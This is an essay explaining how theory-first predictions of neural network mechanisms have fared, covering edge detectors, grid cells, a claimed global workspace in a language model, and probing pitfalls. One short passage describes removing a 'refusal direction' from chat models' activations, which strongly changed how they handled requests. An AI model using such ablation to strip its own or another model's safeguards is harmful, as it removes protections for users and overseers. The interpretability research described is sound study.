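# Predicting the internal mechanisms of neural networks from theory, and how such predictions have fared

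## What counts as predicting a mechanism before anyone has seen it?

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on many numbers, called weights, which an automatic training procedure adjusts until the program does its task well. Engineers choose the procedure, the data and the general layout of the network, but not the steps by which the trained network turns an input into an output. They almost never understand those steps either, as Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work them out.

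A mechanism here means a representation or computation inside a trained network that helps cause its outputs. Researchers have found most known mechanisms through observation-first discovery, in which they examine a trained network, notice something, and then explain it if they can. In a smaller body of work, they start from a general principle, derive what a network ought to contain, and only then check. A theory-first prediction is a claim derived this way before anyone has looked for the mechanism in the system concerned. If such predictions were reliable, they would give some knowledge of networks that do not exist yet or are too large to inspect in detail. Judging their reliability first requires agreement on what counts as a theory-first prediction.

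### Inside a network

Each layer of a neural network takes in a list of numbers, multiplies it by a table of weights, and usually passes the result through a simple nonlinear function, such as one that replaces every negative number with zero. The list that a layer computes for one input is called the layer's activation. Researchers treat an activation as a vector, a point in a space with as many dimensions as the list has entries, and describe much of what they find as directions and shapes in that space.

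Training typically starts from random weights. A loss function measures how badly the network does on the data, and gradient descent moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η∇L(θ(t))

Here θ stands for all the weights, L for the loss, ∇L for the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, and η for the learning rate, which sets the step size. Many training runs add weight decay, which pulls the weights slightly towards zero, so training tends to favour solutions with small weights. Researchers can inspect all of this. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that such a theory is emerging. They stress that researchers can record every weight and activation, and they see complexity as the obstacle rather than lack of access.

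Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector for each token position. This vector is the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. Attention heads move information between positions: for each token, a head computes how much weight to give to other tokens and adds the weighted mixture to the stream. A second component, the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), transforms each position separately. With h(ℓ) for the stream after layer ℓ, the whole layer amounts to

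h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention output + MLP output

so the stream at any depth is the original input vector plus everything that the components have added since. That lets an analyst take a computation apart into contributions, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*.

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, often as a direction in activation space. A circuit is a set of connected components that carries out one identifiable computation. A probe is a simple model, usually linear, trained to read a chosen quantity from activations. An intervention is a change to an activation or a weight, made to test whether the output changes as a hypothesis implies.

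Barez and colleagues illustrate the difference between probing and intervening with an experiment by Arditi and colleagues. For each chat model, the experimenters subtracted the average activation on prompts it complies with from the average on prompts it refuses, which gave a direction in the residual stream. Measuring how far a new activation lies along that direction is a kind of probing. Adding the direction to the stream or removing it is an intervention, and doing so strongly changed how the models handled requests. The result does not establish that a model has no other representation of refusal.

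### Principles, and what follows from them

A first principle here is a premise that a theorist can state without examining the network's internals. Some premises concern the task. If no predictor can do well without tracking some quantity, a network that does well must encode that quantity somewhere. Others concern symmetry. If moving every hour on a clock face by the same amount leaves a problem unchanged, one might expect a solution that treats the hours alike. A transformer's fixed number of layers limits how many steps it can perform in sequence, which rules out some algorithms. Premises can also come from the statistics of the data and from the training rule, since gradient descent and weight decay make some solutions easier to reach than others.

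Theories built on such premises often predict things that are not mechanisms. Simon and colleagues describe a mathematical analysis of how training depends on a network's width, which lets engineers tune the learning rate on a small model and use it on a large one. This is a real success of theory, but it concerns how well training goes and leaves open what the network computes. Forecasts of behaviour also leave the mechanism open. Sharkey and colleagues mention a small transformer that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces. A person might do the sums with simple carrying, but the network used a method based on Fourier transforms, which researchers understood only in retrospect. A correct forecast that the network would learn to add would not have identified this method.

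People use the labels "top-down" and "bottom-up" in opposite senses. Simon and colleagues call reasoning from general principles to a particular network bottom-up, because it builds up from the mathematics, though it could as naturally be called top-down. They reserve top-down for theories that begin with an observation and try to explain it. Interpretability researchers apply the same terms to their methods, where bottom-up usually means starting from neurons and circuits, and top-down means starting from a high-level concept and searching for it inside the network. "Theory-first" and "observation-first" are clearer because they state where the reasoning starts.

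### Prediction and accommodation

A theory may fit a fact because the theorist built it to. Philosophers of science call this accommodation, and they have long disagreed about whether it supports a theory less than prediction does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) traces the dispute to William Whewell, who thought a theory could not predict a surprising result by chance, and John Stuart Mill, who thought such successes impressed only "the ignorant vulgar".

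Karl Popper favoured prediction. He held that a scientific theory must imply something that could turn out false, which a theory flexible enough to explain any outcome does not do. Imre Lakatos applied a similar standard to whole research programmes, which he thought make progress only if they keep predicting unexpected facts. Both men judged a fact's novelty by when it became known, and this soon looked odd. Astronomers knew about Mercury's irregular orbit well before Einstein's general theory of relativity explained it. Elie Zahar argued that the orbit still counted in Einstein's favour because Einstein had not used it to construct the theory.

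John Worrall developed this idea, and one of his examples comes from astronomy. Seen from Earth, a planet such as Mars sometimes stops and moves backwards for a while before going forward again. Ptolemy's astronomy, with the Earth at the centre, could reproduce these reversals only by giving each planet an extra circular motion and adjusting it to match. In Copernicus's astronomy, the reversals follow directly from the Earth being a planet that overtakes others and is overtaken by them. Everyone already knew about the reversals, so neither theory predicted them before they were observed. But Copernicus could arrive at his central claim without them, while Ptolemy needed them to set his circles. On Worrall's account, a fact used to fix an adjustable part of a theory supports the adjusted version only if the theory's core has support from elsewhere.

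John Maynard Keynes argued that it doesn't matter whether a hypothesis comes before or after the evidence. A hypothesis proposed in advance usually has independent grounds, and it is those grounds that strengthen it; a lucky guess gains nothing by coming early. That seems right, but outsiders can rarely see all of a theorist's grounds, or how freely the theorist adjusted the hypothesis along the way. Douglas and Magnus, in *State of the field*, argue that this is true of science generally. Because nobody has perfect information, successful prediction gives assurance that inspecting the finished theory may not. They add that it is fairly easy to establish whether a prediction came before the evidence, and much harder to establish whether a theorist used evidence that was already available.

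Neural collapse is a borderline case. In 2020 Papyan and colleagues found that, late in training, the final activations of an image classifier cluster tightly around one point per class, with the points all equally far apart. Theorists later showed that this arrangement minimises the loss when training includes a little weight decay. Because the explanation came after the observation, it is accommodation if we judge by timing alone. By Worrall's standard it deserves more credit than that, since the arrangement follows from the loss and the weight decay without special adjustment, though still less than a forecast would have earned, because the theorists knew the result when they chose their simplifying assumptions.

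### Four tests

A prediction made from theory is more credible if it came before the observation, was specific enough to be proven wrong, held up when researchers intervened on the network, and also held in models that weren't built to test it.

Timing is the easiest criterion to check when there is a dated paper or a registered forecast. If the observation came first, we can ask, as Worrall does, whether the theorist could have reached the claim without it. A prediction can also be only partly independent of earlier observations. If others have already found a mechanism in an older network, expecting it in a new one is still a prediction about the new network, but it is partly extrapolation.

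Specificity depends on what the researchers commit to beforehand. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026), an interpretability preprint, argues that a sceptic can't tell whether a claim such as "this head is an induction head" (a head that helps continue repeated patterns) describes a real mechanism or a story fitted to noise. Its remedy is to fix a numerical threshold before the analysis, so that a claim that misses it has failed and nobody can quietly replace it with a weaker one.

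The case for intervening on a network is that it can contain information it doesn't use. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, cite evidence that language models encode grammatical properties even when the task does not require them. A probe would find those properties, but an intervention might show that they don't affect the output. Effects on the output can also be hard to interpret. When experimenters switch off an attention head, later components can partly compensate, so the measured effect mixes the head's own contribution with the response of everything downstream. Hu and colleagues therefore ask for more than evidence that something changed. A good prediction states which quantities should change, where in the network, and which should stay the same.

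Generality matters because so much theory is checked on toy models, small networks trained on artificial data whose structure is fully known. A success there shows that the derivation works when its assumptions hold, and the designer of the toy model has often made sure that they do. It doesn't show that they hold in a language model trained on ordinary text. Whether a prediction generalizes can also depend on what it describes. In studies that Hu and colleagues review, the algorithm a circuit carried out stayed fairly constant across training and model size while the components carrying it out changed. In such a case, a prediction about the algorithm could hold even though one about a particular attention head would fail.

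### One claim, vague and specific

Someone might claim, for example, that a language model represents the date a text was written. In its weakest form, this means that a probe trained somewhere in the network can guess the date better than chance. Almost no result could refute that, because if a probe fails at one layer, researchers can try others, and if a linear probe fails, a more flexible one may succeed.

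*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) adapts three conditions from Harding that make the claim much stricter. The activations must carry information about the date. The model must use that information, so that removing it harms performance on tasks where the date matters. And it must be possible for the representation to be wrong, so transplanting the relevant part of an activation from a March text into a July text should make the model more likely to treat the July text as one from March.

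Nothing so far has relied on a theory. Suppose a theorist reasons from the data. Weather, holidays and school terms recur every year, so texts from 31 December resemble texts from 1 January more than either resembles texts from July. From this she derives that a model's average activations for the days of the year lie, in order, on a closed loop. She specifies the layers where she expects the loop and the error she will tolerate. She also predicts that moving an activation a quarter of the way round the loop should shift the model's answers about the month by three months without changing its answers about the author's nationality.

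This version can fail in several ways. The days might form a line, with January at one end and December at the other. The loop might exist but not affect any answer. Or the arrangement might appear in one model and be missing from the next. The theorist would learn something different from each failure, which is much of the reason to want specific predictions.

### Why the record is hard to read

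Readers can seldom tell from a published paper the order in which the work was done. Douglas and Magnus imagine a scientist who secretly gathers evidence, adjusts her theory to fit, and then announces as a prediction the result she already has. Such deception is probably rare, but a milder version can happen without dishonesty. A theorist derives a result, finds that it matches a network poorly, realises that one assumption was unrealistic, and changes it. The paper then presents the corrected derivation, followed by the experiment that confirms it. The correction may well improve the theory, but the match doesn't count as a successful prediction unless the corrected theory also holds on a new network.

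Unpublished failures distort the record further. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a study that compared many infant experiences, such as weaning and toilet training, with later personality traits. The study found some high correlations, as one would expect by chance from so many comparisons. The same thing could happen in a field where many groups derive many predictions and write up only the ones that work, even if no group does anything wrong. Psychology responded to such problems with pre-registration, in which researchers file their hypotheses and analysis plans before collecting data. Interpretability has isolated examples of this, including a set of forecasts about a maze-solving network, but no record that would let a reader count the failed predictions.

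Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, warned that a probe's score reflects the probe's own ability to learn the task as well as the content of the activations. Their check is to give the probe a control task with arbitrary labels, which it can only learn for itself. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one probe reached 74.48% accuracy when the experimenters had assigned each distinct word a random part of speech, only 19.80 points below its score with the real ones. That paper also questions whether the control task isolates the probe's own contribution.

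*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after an experiment in which a standard brain-scan analysis found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon. The paper reports a test in which BERT, an older language model, processed 300 sentences from film reviews after all its weights had been replaced with random ones. A simple probe could still tell positive reviews from negative ones with better than trivial accuracy, because a random network preserves some information about which words a sentence contains. A successful probe alone is therefore no evidence that training produced anything.

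Interventions offer only partial protection. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* collects cases in which methods for finding circuits, and for matching a network to a proposed causal model, also returned explanations for random networks. In trained networks, several incompatible explanations can fit the same behaviour, because large networks often contain more than one route to an answer. The paper recommends running the same analysis on a randomised copy of the network and comparing the results. The theorist with her calendar would therefore look for the loop in an untrained model too. Finding it there with the same accuracy would cast serious doubt on her account of what the network had learned from the seasons.

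## Do theories of the brain hold inside artificial networks?

Neuroscientists were deriving neural codes from general principles for decades before anyone could record every weight and activation of a large network. Some of their theories now seem to describe systems that nobody had in mind at the time. The timing of these predictions is easier to judge than usual, because nobody could have adjusted a theory from 1961 to fit a network trained in 2012. But someone must first translate a theory about neurons into predictions about vectors and layers, and that person often already knows what the network looks like.

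### Efficient coding and edge detectors

In 1959 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel reported that many cells in a cat's visual cortex respond to a bar or edge only when it is at a particular angle and in one small part of the scene. They later found similar cells in monkeys. In 1961 Horace Barlow proposed the efficient coding hypothesis, which holds that sensory neurons remove redundancy from their input so that they can represent the same scene with fewer impulses. Neighbouring points in a scene usually have similar brightness, so a separate signal for each point would mostly repeat the signals beside it. In that form the hypothesis did not predict the shape of any cell's response, so the discovery of cells that respond to edges could not refute it.

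Bruno Olshausen and David Field made the idea precise enough to compute in 1996. They treated a small patch of a photograph, I(x,y), as a sum of patterns φᵢ(x,y), each multiplied by a strength aᵢ, and searched for the patterns that minimise

E = Σₓ,ᵧ [I(x,y) − Σᵢ aᵢφᵢ(x,y)]² + λ Σᵢ S(aᵢ)

The first term measures how badly the sum reproduces the patch. In the second, S is a function such as |a| or log(1 + a²), which penalizes many weak patterns more than a few strong ones, and λ sets the weight of that penalty. For each patch, the program finds the best strengths with the patterns held fixed. It then changes the patterns slightly to reduce the remaining error, and repeats this over many patches.

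Olshausen and Field fitted 192 patterns to patches of 16 by 16 pixels cut from ten photographs of natural scenes. The patterns started out random and became short stripes, each confined to a small area and tilted at one angle, much like the preferred stimuli of Hubel and Wiesel's cells. Photographs consist largely of smooth regions with edges between them, and one pattern shaped like a piece of edge, used at a large strength, can account for a real edge. Principal component analysis, which removes correlations between pixels but does not reward sparseness, gives patterns that spread across the whole patch. The sparseness penalty was therefore essential for producing edge detectors.

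As an explanation of the cortex, this was accommodation rather than prediction, because the cells had been known for decades. The fit was also imperfect. In 2002 Dario Ringach compared the patterns with measurements from macaque monkeys and found that many real cells had rounder, less stripy responses. Martin Rehn and Friedrich Sommer got a closer fit in 2007 by limiting how many patterns could be active at once. The theory lets theorists choose the penalty, and here they adjusted it already knowing the monkey data.

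Artificial networks offered a new test. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained a convolutional network, which slides small filters across an image, to sort 1.2 million photographs into a thousand categories. Its first layer had 96 filters, each 11 by 11 pixels with three colour channels. After training, most of them were either stripes at various angles and widths or blobs of colour. The network was trained only to predict the correct labels, with no term in the loss for reconstructing its input or keeping its activations sparse.

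Anyone who knew the cortex or the 1996 result would have expected the stripes, though it was new for classification alone to produce them. Krizhevsky and his co-authors also found something with no counterpart in efficient coding. They had split the network across two graphics processors with limited communication between them. On every run, whatever the starting weights, the filters on one processor became largely colour-blind and those on the other largely colour-specific.

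Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus then looked more closely at a network of this kind and found that its first layer covered very fine and very coarse patterns but little in between. They shrank the filters to 7 by 7 pixels and moved them across the image in smaller steps, which gave more varied filters and better classification. The exact set of edge detectors therefore depended on engineering choices as well as on the statistics of photographs. In the deeper layers they found features that responded to corners, textures, and then parts of objects such as dogs' faces. Efficient coding had not predicted any of these as specifically as it had predicted edge detectors.

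Edge detectors still do well on most of the four tests. The derivation came sixteen years before the 2012 network, and its result could have turned out false. Jason Yosinski and colleagues remarked in 2014 that the filters are so common in networks trained on natural images that finding anything else makes researchers suspect a bug. Intervention matters less than usual here because first-layer filters act directly on pixels, so anyone can read off what they compute. An untrained first layer looks like static, so random weights would not have given the same result.

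The weakness is in the derivation. Olshausen and Field obtained edges from reconstruction plus sparseness, and the classifier reached them with neither term in its loss. What the two have in common is the photographs. The prediction therefore succeeded more broadly than its premises justified, which suggests that the structure of natural images does much of the work and that several different objectives lead to the same filters. It gives little support to the narrower claim that networks minimise anything like E. (The same objective later became a tool for taking apart the activations of language models.)

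### Grid cells

Theorists trained artificial networks to explain grid cells in the brain. Neuroscientists discovered these cells in rats in 2005. Each one fires whenever the animal stands on any corner of an imaginary lattice of triangles covering the floor. Each corner has six neighbours, so people also call the pattern hexagonal. Rats can track their position from their speed and heading alone, which is called path integration, and grid cells seemed to be part of the mechanism. *Accurate path integration in continuous attractor network models of grid cells* (2008) described a hand-designed network that tracked position accurately from velocity and produced grid-like responses as it did so. This showed that such a mechanism could work, but left open whether a network that learned the task would arrive at the same one.

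In 2018, Christopher Cueva and Xue-Xin Wei trained recurrent networks, which feed their own state back in at each time step, to output position given speed and direction. Some units developed lattice-like responses similar to those of grid cells in the brain, though in a square enclosure the lattice tended to be closer to square than to the hexagonal pattern of grid cells. In the same year, Andrea Banino and colleagues at DeepMind trained a network to predict the activity of simulated place cells, each of which fires in one region of a room. About a quarter of the 512 units in one layer had grid-like responses. These disappeared when the team trained the network without dropout, which randomly switches off units during training.

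Ben Sorscher and colleagues supplied a derivation in 2019. Suppose that the place cells the network has to predict cover a room evenly. The best patterns for reproducing their activity are then plane waves, which are ripples with one width and one direction. If each target cell has an excited centre and an inhibited surround, ripples of one particular width do best, in any direction. Now forbid the network's units from going below zero. This adds a term to the calculation that rewards groups of three waves satisfying

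k₁ + k₂ + k₃ = 0

where each k is an arrow giving a wave's direction and fineness. Three arrows of equal length can only sum to zero if they point 120 degrees apart, and three such waves added together make a hexagonal lattice. So the theory gives conditions for hexagonal grids, and also conditions under which they should not form.

Rylan Schaeffer, Mikail Khona and Ila Fiete tested how much depended on those conditions. In a 2022 study, they trained more than 11,000 networks on path integration, varying the architecture, the form of the output and the settings of the simulated place cells. Nearly all the networks learned to track position, but only about a tenth developed grid-like responses, even counting networks with just one grid-like unit. Networks that output plain coordinates did not develop hexagonal grids. Grids appeared when the targets had the centre-and-surround shape, within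 a limited range of widths, and the chosen width largely set the grid's spacing. When the place cells had a more realistic mixture of sizes, the grids disappeared. Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete concluded that researchers had in effect put the pattern into the networks through the targets.

Sorscher, Surya Ganguli and colleagues replied that the 2019 theory had correctly predicted when the grids would and would not appear. By their account, only three settings have to be right, and the theory specifies all three. Schaeffer and his co-authors answered in 2023 that this conceded their main point, since path integration alone was not producing the grids. They added that the theory matched the trained networks only roughly.

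The two sides were partly defending different claims. The sweep shows that learning to track position does not in general lead networks to develop hexagonal grids. The narrower claim, that networks with these targets and non-negative units develop them, survives, and it is the better prediction because it also specifies when grids should not appear. But one of its conditions is the shape of a target that the experimenter supplies, so it tells us little about what a network would develop if nobody had designed its outputs with grid cells in mind.

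Other results further weaken the link between grid-like units and path integration. Li, Deng and Wang (2020), in *Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks*, found grid-like behaviour in networks that used vision to navigate, "under a proper setting of training parameters", and even in feedforward networks doing non-spatial tasks. If the pattern arises that easily, it is weak evidence that a network is integrating a path. Removing grid-like units has had mixed effects. When Banino and colleagues silenced the grid-like units in a navigating agent, its performance fell more than when they silenced other units. But Vemund Schøyen and colleagues reported in 2023 that, in a network of the Sorscher type, removing the units with the highest grid scores did little harm. Path integration depended on other units, whose responses looked more like bands.

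The evidence that grid cells serve path integration remains strong in animals. In *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?*, Dorrell and Whittington (2026) review twenty years of work and find broad agreement that the cells serve this purpose as a biologically plausible, high-fidelity code for position. They cite experiments in which disrupting the cells impairs tasks that depend on path integration. A theory can be largely right about a brain and still be a poor guide to what gradient descent will produce on the same task without the constraints under which the brain evolved.

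### A workspace in a language model

Global workspace theory is a theory of consciousness that Bernard Baars proposed in 1988. It holds that the brain contains many specialised processors working in parallel and largely in isolation, and that we become conscious of a piece of information when it enters a shared workspace that all of them can read. Stanislas Dehaene, Jean-Pierre Changeux and Lionel Naccache later proposed that a network of neurons with long-range connections serves as this workspace, amplifying one representation and sharing it across the cortex (restated in Dehaene and Naccache, 2026, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*).

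The theory predicts that entry to the workspace is all-or-none. About 250 milliseconds after a stimulus strong enough to reach awareness, activity should surge and spread, which the theory calls ignition, while activity from a slightly weaker stimulus should die out. The workspace should also have a very small capacity, so that attending to one thing delays or blocks another. Philosophers dispute whether any of this explains subjective experience, but the predictions can be tested without settling that.

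Few people seem to have expected an ordinary language model to have a workspace. In *Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?* (2023), David Chalmers noted that a number of people had observed that standard models did not seem to have one, and he pointed instead to extended systems with a shared space between modules. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic reported a workspace in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model the company had released the previous year.

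The team took five functional properties from research on conscious access. A person can report accessible information, bring it to mind or dismiss it at will, use it in step-by-step reasoning, and apply the same content to many different operations, but does not need it for routine processing. The team searched only for the first property, by building a tool that finds directions in the residual stream that make the model more likely to say a given word. They then checked whether those directions had the other four properties. This test could have failed, because directions chosen for their effect on words might have had nothing to do with reasoning.

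The tool, called the Jacobian lens, starts from a question about cause. If we nudge the residual stream at layer ℓ and position t, how much does the final residual stream change, at that position and at later ones? For a small nudge, the answer is a table of derivatives, known as a Jacobian. The lens averages this table over positions and over a thousand prompts:

J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t), over prompts and all t′ ≥ t

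Multiplying an activation by J(ℓ) and then applying the model's output step gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens are those the activation would, on average, make the model more likely to output, now or later. Averaging matters because the derivative on any single prompt mixes a general tendency to output "spider", for example, with how the model is using the concept of spiders in that prompt. An older tool, the logit lens, applies the output step directly, without J(ℓ), and works less well in earlier layers.

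Each token thus gets one direction per layer. The team defines the J-space as the activations one can build by adding non-negative amounts of a few of these directions, usually no more than 25. It typically accounts for less than a tenth of the variance in the model's activations.

### What the interventions showed

To test whether the model's reports depend on the J-space, the team split its internal representation of a concept into the part inside the J-space and the remainder. The J-space part carried only 6 to 7% of the variance. The team asked the model to think of an item in some category, such as a sport, and then swapped one part of the chosen item's representation for the same part of another item's. Swapping the J-space part put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the remainder did so in 5% of trials, and in none once the team stopped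 the concept from re-entering the J-space downstream.

Instructions could also change the contents. When the model was told to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying an unrelated sentence about a painting, it copied the sentence correctly, and "orange" ranked first in the lens readout partway through. Telling the model to ignore a topic produced a weaker signal for that topic than telling it to think about it, but a stronger one than not mentioning the topic.

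To test reasoning, the team used prompts that require an unstated intermediate step. Given a prompt for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, the model outputs "eight", and "spider" appears in the lens although neither the prompt nor the answer contains it. When the team replaced the spider direction with the ant direction, the answer became six. Across 50 such prompts, these swaps produced the matching answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5. Results for flexible use were less consistent. A single swap of one country, month, animal or number for another should change the answer to any question about the original, but swaps did so in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength. They worked best for countries and worst for numbers.

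The sharpest test concerned routine processing. The team gave the model a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space while it read the question. The model then said the passage was in French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked, and it could still detect a French sentence inserted into the text. Over eight passages, the swap changed the answers to the first two tasks almost every time and barely affected the other two. The lens showed the word "Spanish" in all four tasks, including the two that did not depend on it.

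Gurnee and colleagues then removed the ten strongest J-lens directions at every position across a band of layers, except those for tokens that the model was about to output. With the heaviest ablation, accuracy on two-step factual questions fell almost to zero. Performance barely changed on multiple-choice knowledge questions, sentiment classification and finding answers in a text, but became much worse on translation, summarising and writing sonnets. Performance on arithmetic word problems fell much less when the model wrote out its working than when it had to answer directly, which fits the idea that the J-space holds intermediate results that the model would otherwise write out.

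These results satisfy the intervention test better than almost any in the earlier two cases, and they include effects that should be absent as well as effects that should be present. However, the team chose tasks for which the difference between flexible and automatic seemed clear, and they say they cannot predict whether an arbitrary task will use the J-space. They also suggest that "automatic" could be defined as whatever does not need the J-space, but the claim that automatic tasks bypass it would then be true by definition.

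### The tests that the brain theorists asked for

Before publication, Anthropic showed a draft to Dehaene and Naccache. They welcomed the parallels but objected that nobody had demonstrated ignition. To test for it, they proposed presenting a stimulus at increasing strengths and checking whether the J-space switches on abruptly while earlier layers respond in proportion. They also asked whether holding two things at once would cause interference in the model, as it does in people. This is the closest the record comes to theory-first prediction, because the theorists stated what they expected before the team ran the analyses.

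The team responded by blending two country names. In sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___", they replaced the country's input vector with a mixture,

(1 − α)·B + α·A

and raised α from 0 to 1, for sixteen pairs of countries and forty sentences. In early layers the activation moved smoothly from B to A. From a point a little over a third of the way through the network, it stayed near one country and then jumped to the other. That is also roughly where the lens starts to give coherent readouts. For the most ambiguous mixtures, the responses in later layers fell into two groups across different sentences, as Dehaene and Naccache had suggested they might.

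The prediction succeeded, with two reservations. First, the experiment makes two interpretations compete, so one of them always wins, and it does not test the other half of ignition, in which a weak stimulus never enters the workspace. Second, the jump also appears in the full activation, though somewhat less abruptly than in the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues cite earlier work by Janiak and colleagues, who found that middle layers often hold steady as an input changes and then switch sharply. Someone who knew that result could have predicted the jump without any theory of consciousness.

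The model could hold two concepts at the same token position, but it had trouble doing a multi-step sum while holding another concept. Dehaene and Naccache describe this interference as moderate and consider it unclear whether the model's limits resemble human ones.

The capacities of the model and of human working memory are hard to express in the same units. About 25 J-lens directions are active at a typical position, while human working memory is usually said to hold three or four items, but many of the 25 are near-synonyms or facets of one idea. When the model read lists of unrelated words, only about six of the words so far were detectable at any moment across all the relevant layers, and one or two in any single layer. When the words were all animals, nearly the whole list of 80 was detectable after the first few, including animals the model had not reached yet. The team think the model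 was representing the category. The capacity is therefore 25, six or one, depending on what counts as an item, and a theory that predicts only that capacity is limited is compatible with all three.

Two further suggestions led to more distinctive results. In people, learning to connect two events across a gap seems to need awareness, while learning to connect overlapping ones does not. Anthropic built a rough equivalent from word sequences in which the first word determines the last. In preliminary results, ablating the J-space hurt completion when distracting words filled the gap and left it intact when there was no gap. The second test was based on experiments in which people must avoid an obvious response. The model read a passage that hinted at France and was asked to name either that country or a different one. Removing the France direction from early workspace layers barely affected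 the model's ability to name France, but made it give France about five times as often when it was supposed to name another country. Deleting a word's direction ought to make the word less likely, so the brain theory led to a result that inspecting the model with the lens alone might not have suggested.

### Where the analogy breaks down

In the brain, feedback loops keep the contents of the workspace active, but a transformer has no such loops within a single pass from input to output. Gurnee and colleagues answer that a stack of layers can imitate a loop for as many steps as there are layers, and that the model can carry results further by writing them out as text and reading them back. Dehaene and Naccache partly accept both points but still consider the lack of self-sustaining activity a key difference. They argue that a model processes information only in response to input, so it cannot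 reproduce the resting brain activity that sleep and anaesthesia disrupt.

Their theory also predicted dedicated workspace neurons with a particular shape, concentrated in particular regions. The J-space has no dedicated units, and its directions run through the same units that carry everything else. Dehaene and Naccache call this an implementation detail for machine consciousness, and they may be right. But the prediction was among the theory's most specific claims about mechanism, and it did not hold in the model. The Anthropic team also did not find clearly separate processors for a workspace to connect. And because a transformer's attention can look up any earlier position, the model has less need than a brain to keep something active in order to remember it.

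The functional part of the theory, which concerns what accessible information is for, did carry over. The structural part also has some support. The model's MLP layers amplify J-lens directions up to about ten times as strongly as random ones, and a small set of attention heads copies them between positions. Disabling the top 1% of heads on this measure reduced the rate at which the model could report a concept planted in its activations from 54% to 9%. Disabling random heads in the same layers did not reduce it.

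### Replications and criticism

Neel Nanda, who leads language-model interpretability at Google DeepMind, and two collaborators repeated several of the experiments on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B. Their lens used 25 prompts instead of a thousand, and they found that the method took little compute and was fairly easy to reproduce. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026), Nanda considers whether the two-step results might be spurious because swapping France for China changes the capital only if the France direction already contains some Paris. Gurnee and colleagues had checked for this and found that swapping the intermediate step took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answer, by a median of 17% of the network's depth, which suggests that the model had not yet computed the answer. Nanda finds this persuasive, although the two swaps worked about equally well on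 some of the Qwen prompts he looked at.

Nanda also offers an explanation that needs no brain theory. A model that performs several steps in one pass must store the intermediate results somewhere, and the residual stream is the only route between layers. If many circuits write a concept and many others read it, a single shared direction means that each circuit doesn't have to learn its own format. We should therefore expect some kind of working memory in any capable transformer. Nanda proposed this explanation after seeing the results, so it isn't a prediction, but its premises come from the architecture and the task, not from the lens results. If it is right, the evidence supports a working memory much more firmly than a global workspace in Baars's sense. In his review, Nanda acknowledges that the workspace hypothesis made useful predictions and warns against reading too much into analysis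 done after the fact.

Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long draw a related distinction in their part of the *External commentary* that Anthropic published with the paper. They think the paper has strong evidence for a privileged set of representations, but they are less sure that these form a unified stream with shared mechanisms for entering it and having effects. A workspace as the theory describes it would also require separate modules. They add that the lens picks out directions with large effects on future output, so it is not very surprising if those directions are influential inside the network. Erik Hoel objects more harshly in *Anthropic's Global Workvibes Theory*, where he argues that the claim is unfalsifiable because the team dropped most requirements for a workspace except those that naturally accompany reportability.

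That goes too far. The Spanish passage could have turned into French, or the model could have solved two-step questions without the J-space. Either result would have counted against the claim. Hoel has a stronger point about the name, since each feature of the brain theory that failed to carry over was treated as a difference between brains and transformers rather than as a refutation.

Later work on open models concerns the lens more than the theory. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) finds a division between early and late layers in Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that handles images and text. The division is visible even when the lens is fitted on one prompt. In *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) conclude from a mathematical analysis that the lens's readout amounts to an expectation over the model's future outputs, made up of short-range predictions of a few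 concepts.

*Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026) warns against treating the readout as a list of what is in the J-space. A concept's rank in the lens correlated only weakly with the coefficient that defines membership (0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement), and that coefficient was exactly zero in 90.9% of activations. The paper also points out that rescaling the residual stream by a different factor at each layer, and compensating in the weights, changes the scale of J(ℓ) without changing the function the network computes. Any comparison between layers that depends on the raw size of J(ℓ) therefore partly reflects an arbitrary choice of units.

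Gurnee and colleagues make one prediction about models they had not examined. They suspect that the workspace they found consists of words because words are all the model can produce. If so, a language model that can also generate images could develop a visual part to its workspace, which a lens built from tokens would miss. The prediction is hard to refute as worded, but it would be a proper test if someone specified the model, the layers and the size of the effect before looking.

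## Did theory foresee how networks pack many features into few dimensions?

Neurons in the deeper layers of a network are often harder to interpret than edge detectors. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) describes a well-known example from 2017, a neuron in an image classifier that responded to two types of animal faces and to car bodies. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. In large language models, neurons with a single clear meaning seem to be rare.

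One possible explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that networks store more features than they have dimensions by giving the features directions that overlap slightly. A layer of 1,000 neurons has room for only 1,000 directions at right angles to each other. If it holds 5,000 features, some of their directions must overlap, and a typical neuron will respond to several features.

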